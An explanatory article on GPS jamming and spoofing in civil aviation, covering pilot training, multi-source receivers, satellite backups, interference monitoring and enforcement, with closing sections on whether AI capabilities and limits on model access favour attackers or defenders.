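All of this is voluntary. EASA judged that the interference was not an "unsafe condition" that would justify a binding directive, though it may issue one later. Whether that was the right decision depends on how many operators follow the advice. In their February action plan, EASA and EUROCONTROL said that training was uneven and that few or no simulators could reproduce interference. They aim to have simulator features available by 2028 but have set no date for deciding whether to make the training compulsory.

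### Trusting the instruments less

Training has to overcome habits that usually keep pilots safe. CANSO gives the example of a pilot who comes out of cloud, sees the runway, and finds that the map shows the aircraft somewhere else. The pilot must ignore the map after years of learning to trust the instruments.

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, measured trust in GPS among 30 student pilots before putting them through simulated spoofing. The students' average confidence was 4.78 out of 6, and more qualified students were more confident. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.055), and the most qualified group had nine people. An earlier study of professional pilots found 5.59, which also suggests that trust rises with experience. If it does, airlines can't assume that their senior captains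 need spoofing training least.

A crew that recognises the problem still has to make the controller understand it. Before a missile struck Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, its pilot told the controller at Grozny that the aircraft had lost both GPS receivers and asked for an approach using a ground beacon. According to CANSO, the controller told the crew to expect a satellite-based approach after the pilot had ruled one out. EASA's bulletin now includes standard phrases for reporting jamming and spoofing, which should reduce such misunderstandings.

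Some airlines already give pilots a map of interference on their tablets. Berz explains that crews can switch GPS off before they enter a marked area and on again afterwards, to keep false data out of other systems. This works only where the map is right. Crews also have to manage without GPS while it is off, and specialists still disagree about when to switch off the terrain warning that depends on it. FlightSafety, a pilot training company, recommends staying above the minimum safe altitude except during take-off and landing, which protects an aircraft from terrain even when the map is wrong.

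### Receivers that compare several sources

Better equipment would do some of this checking for the crew. If the satellite and inertial positions disagree, a computer can detect that one is wrong. With a third source, such as DME, it can reject the one that doesn't match the other two. The sources must be independent, because a hybrid inertial unit that has already absorbed a false GPS position will agree with GPS, and the computer will reject the correct DME position. Berz also wants aircraft to send the checked position and time to every other system, including ADS-B.

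Boeing's data suggest that how well an aircraft recovers from GPS trouble depends partly on its receiver. Boeing's monitoring software, installed on 841 of its 777s and 45 of its 787s, recorded GPS trouble on 90,532 of 305,510 flights up to May 2025, or about 30%. These are mostly long-haul aircraft, so the share is probably higher than for airliners in general. The equipment recovered before landing on 92% of the affected flights, and about 7,200 flights landed with a fault. Recovery from a wrong date or time was less common, at 77% overall, and ranged from 45% to 93% between receiver models. Murphy cautions that the models were exposed to different kinds of interference, so the range partly reflects where the aircraft flew.

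A new receiver standard, which Murphy expects in early 2027, would combine GPS with Galileo on two frequencies, detect interference and recover once the aircraft leaves it. It would also support Galileo's authentication. More satellites don't necessarily help against a jammer that covers all their frequencies, and IATA advises weighing this against the higher cost. An antenna with several elements could help more, because it can become less sensitive in the direction of the interference. Engineers have only begun writing the standards for such antennas, and still have to show that the position remains trustworthy while the antenna adjusts. According to Berz, even simple upgrades take a lot of time.

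### Positioning from other satellites

A receiver can also calculate its position from satellites not built for navigation. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, by the electrical engineer Zak Kassas, proposes using communications satellites such as Starlink as a backup, without help from the company that runs them. As one of these satellites passes, the pitch of its signal drops, like the siren of a passing ambulance. The pattern of the drop depends on the receiver's position, so a receiver that follows several satellites can work out where it is. Starlink satellites fly at about 550 kilometres, compared with some 20,000 for GPS, so for the same transmitted power their signals would arrive more than a thousand times stronger and be much harder to jam.

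"Solved" is too strong a word, at least for aviation. The receiver needs precise orbits, and the operator has no duty to publish them or to keep the signal unchanged. Aviation also requires a guarantee that users will be warned when the position is wrong, and nobody provides one. Murphy lists the idea as a possible backup, but with a question mark. Ships could probably adopt it sooner, because an officer can compare the result with radar and the coastline before relying on it.

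### Warnings from monitoring networks

Warnings let crews prepare, but most arrive late. EASA's weekly list of affected regions helps an airline plan its routes but can't include a jammer that someone switched on an hour ago. In February, EASA and EUROCONTROL wrote that tools for monitoring interference in real time were unavailable. Detecting interference from ships' AIS reports will also produce late warnings until somebody does it continuously.

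A newer method, multilateration from orbit, covers oceans as well as land. The company Aireon calculates an aircraft's position using satellites that receive its ADS-B messages. If the aircraft reports a different position, its GPS is probably wrong. Aireon sells this service and helped write the CANSO guidance that recommends it.

Inconsistent official notices make it harder to warn crews about interference. CANSO reports that authorities worldwide label these notices with 18 different codes, so software can't reliably pick them out for a crew. There is also no common rule for when to cancel a notice, and pilots who keep reading about interference that has stopped will learn to skip the notices.

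### Finding and punishing people who transmit illegally

The risk of getting caught is one of the few parts of an attacker's effort that governments can raise directly. CANSO recommends severe penalties for jamming near airports, tighter controls on owning and exporting jammers, and campaigns to explain that the small "privacy" devices, which many countries already ban, are dangerous. A campaign may do more than a longer sentence to deter someone like the New Jersey driver, who only wanted to hide from his employer.

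In the invented example used earlier with the formula for the number of attackers, A = M × s × w, AI raised s, the share of people with enough skill, from 1% to 20%. To keep the number of attackers from rising, enforcement would have to cut w, the share willing to take the risk, by a factor of 20, from 1% to 0.05%. Quicker detection and a few publicised convictions could reduce w, but probably not by that much.

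Almost none of this affects armed forces. Berz says states have a "duty to complain", first to the neighbouring country and then, if it doesn't answer, to the International Telecommunication Union. The complaint needs airborne measurements that locate the source, because ADS-B data show only the effects. Even a well-proven complaint can't force a state to switch off a transmitter, and IATA notes that some states have kept jamming and spoofing civil flights despite requests from ICAO. Coordination works better with a country's own military, which can announce its tests and stop them when asked.

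### Does AI help defenders as much?

AI helps defenders most when they can change the software themselves. In a US government contest in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at about $152 per task, according to CERT-EU. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, for defensive work only. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, some in code that was decades old. Users who install a repair are protected from that flaw even if an attacker finds it later.

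Defenders still have more work to do per flaw than attackers, who need only one method that works. Defenders have to check each report, write a repair and test that it breaks nothing else. Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to install a repair. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their rewards for reported flaws in January 2026, and the bug-reporting company HackerOne suspended a similar programme in April. CERT-EU attributes both decisions largely to a flood of AI-written reports, many of them poor.

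Machine-checked proofs could ease that burden because they rule out whole classes of flaw at once. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, though in some cases it first had to repair a bug. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had once taken 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits the proof is a barrier even to an attacker with a better model, because the flaw doesn't exist. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, other types of program, or properties that nobody chose to prove.

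A proof of this kind would not stop a false aircraft from appearing on ADS-B, because even perfect receiver software would display it. AI can write receiver software faster and help detect interference, a use CANSO recommends, but it does little to speed up international agreement or installation. Suppose that replacing a signal takes 12 years, with two for design, three for agreement and seven for installation. If AI cut the design time by 80%, the replacement would still take more than ten years. An attacker's preparation is mostly research and programming, so the same cut could shorten four months of it to less than one.

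AI can help network defenders about as much as attackers if the defenders install patches quickly, but with radio signals it helps attackers more.

### Limits on access to strong models

Project Glasswing also withheld Mythos Preview from everyone else. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for security work only to defenders whose identity it has verified. These limits keep attacks from becoming easier or faster for people outside the programmes. They are themselves a form of effort-based protection, because an attacker can steal access, buy it from someone who has it, or wait for an open-weight model that can do the same work.

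The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched its April abilities in October or November 2026. They would match the models whose break-in to AISI's hardest test network was reported on 1 December around June or July 2027. These dates are rough because the gap may change. CERT-EU argued this spring that open-weight models were already level with the best closed ones on some security tests, but it expected closed models to keep their lead for longer at the hardest work, turning flaws into attacks. Once an open-weight model is out, its developer can't withdraw it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

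A six-month lead helps a company that repairs its software in one or two months, because it can complete at least three rounds of repairs before the same ability is freely available. If developers restrict each new model in the same way, defenders keep that lead permanently. The lead does little for a signal that takes ten years to replace, but six months is enough for some of the fallback measures. The radar engineers in CANSO's example changed their clocks at once, and an airline could use the time to train its crews and give them interference maps.
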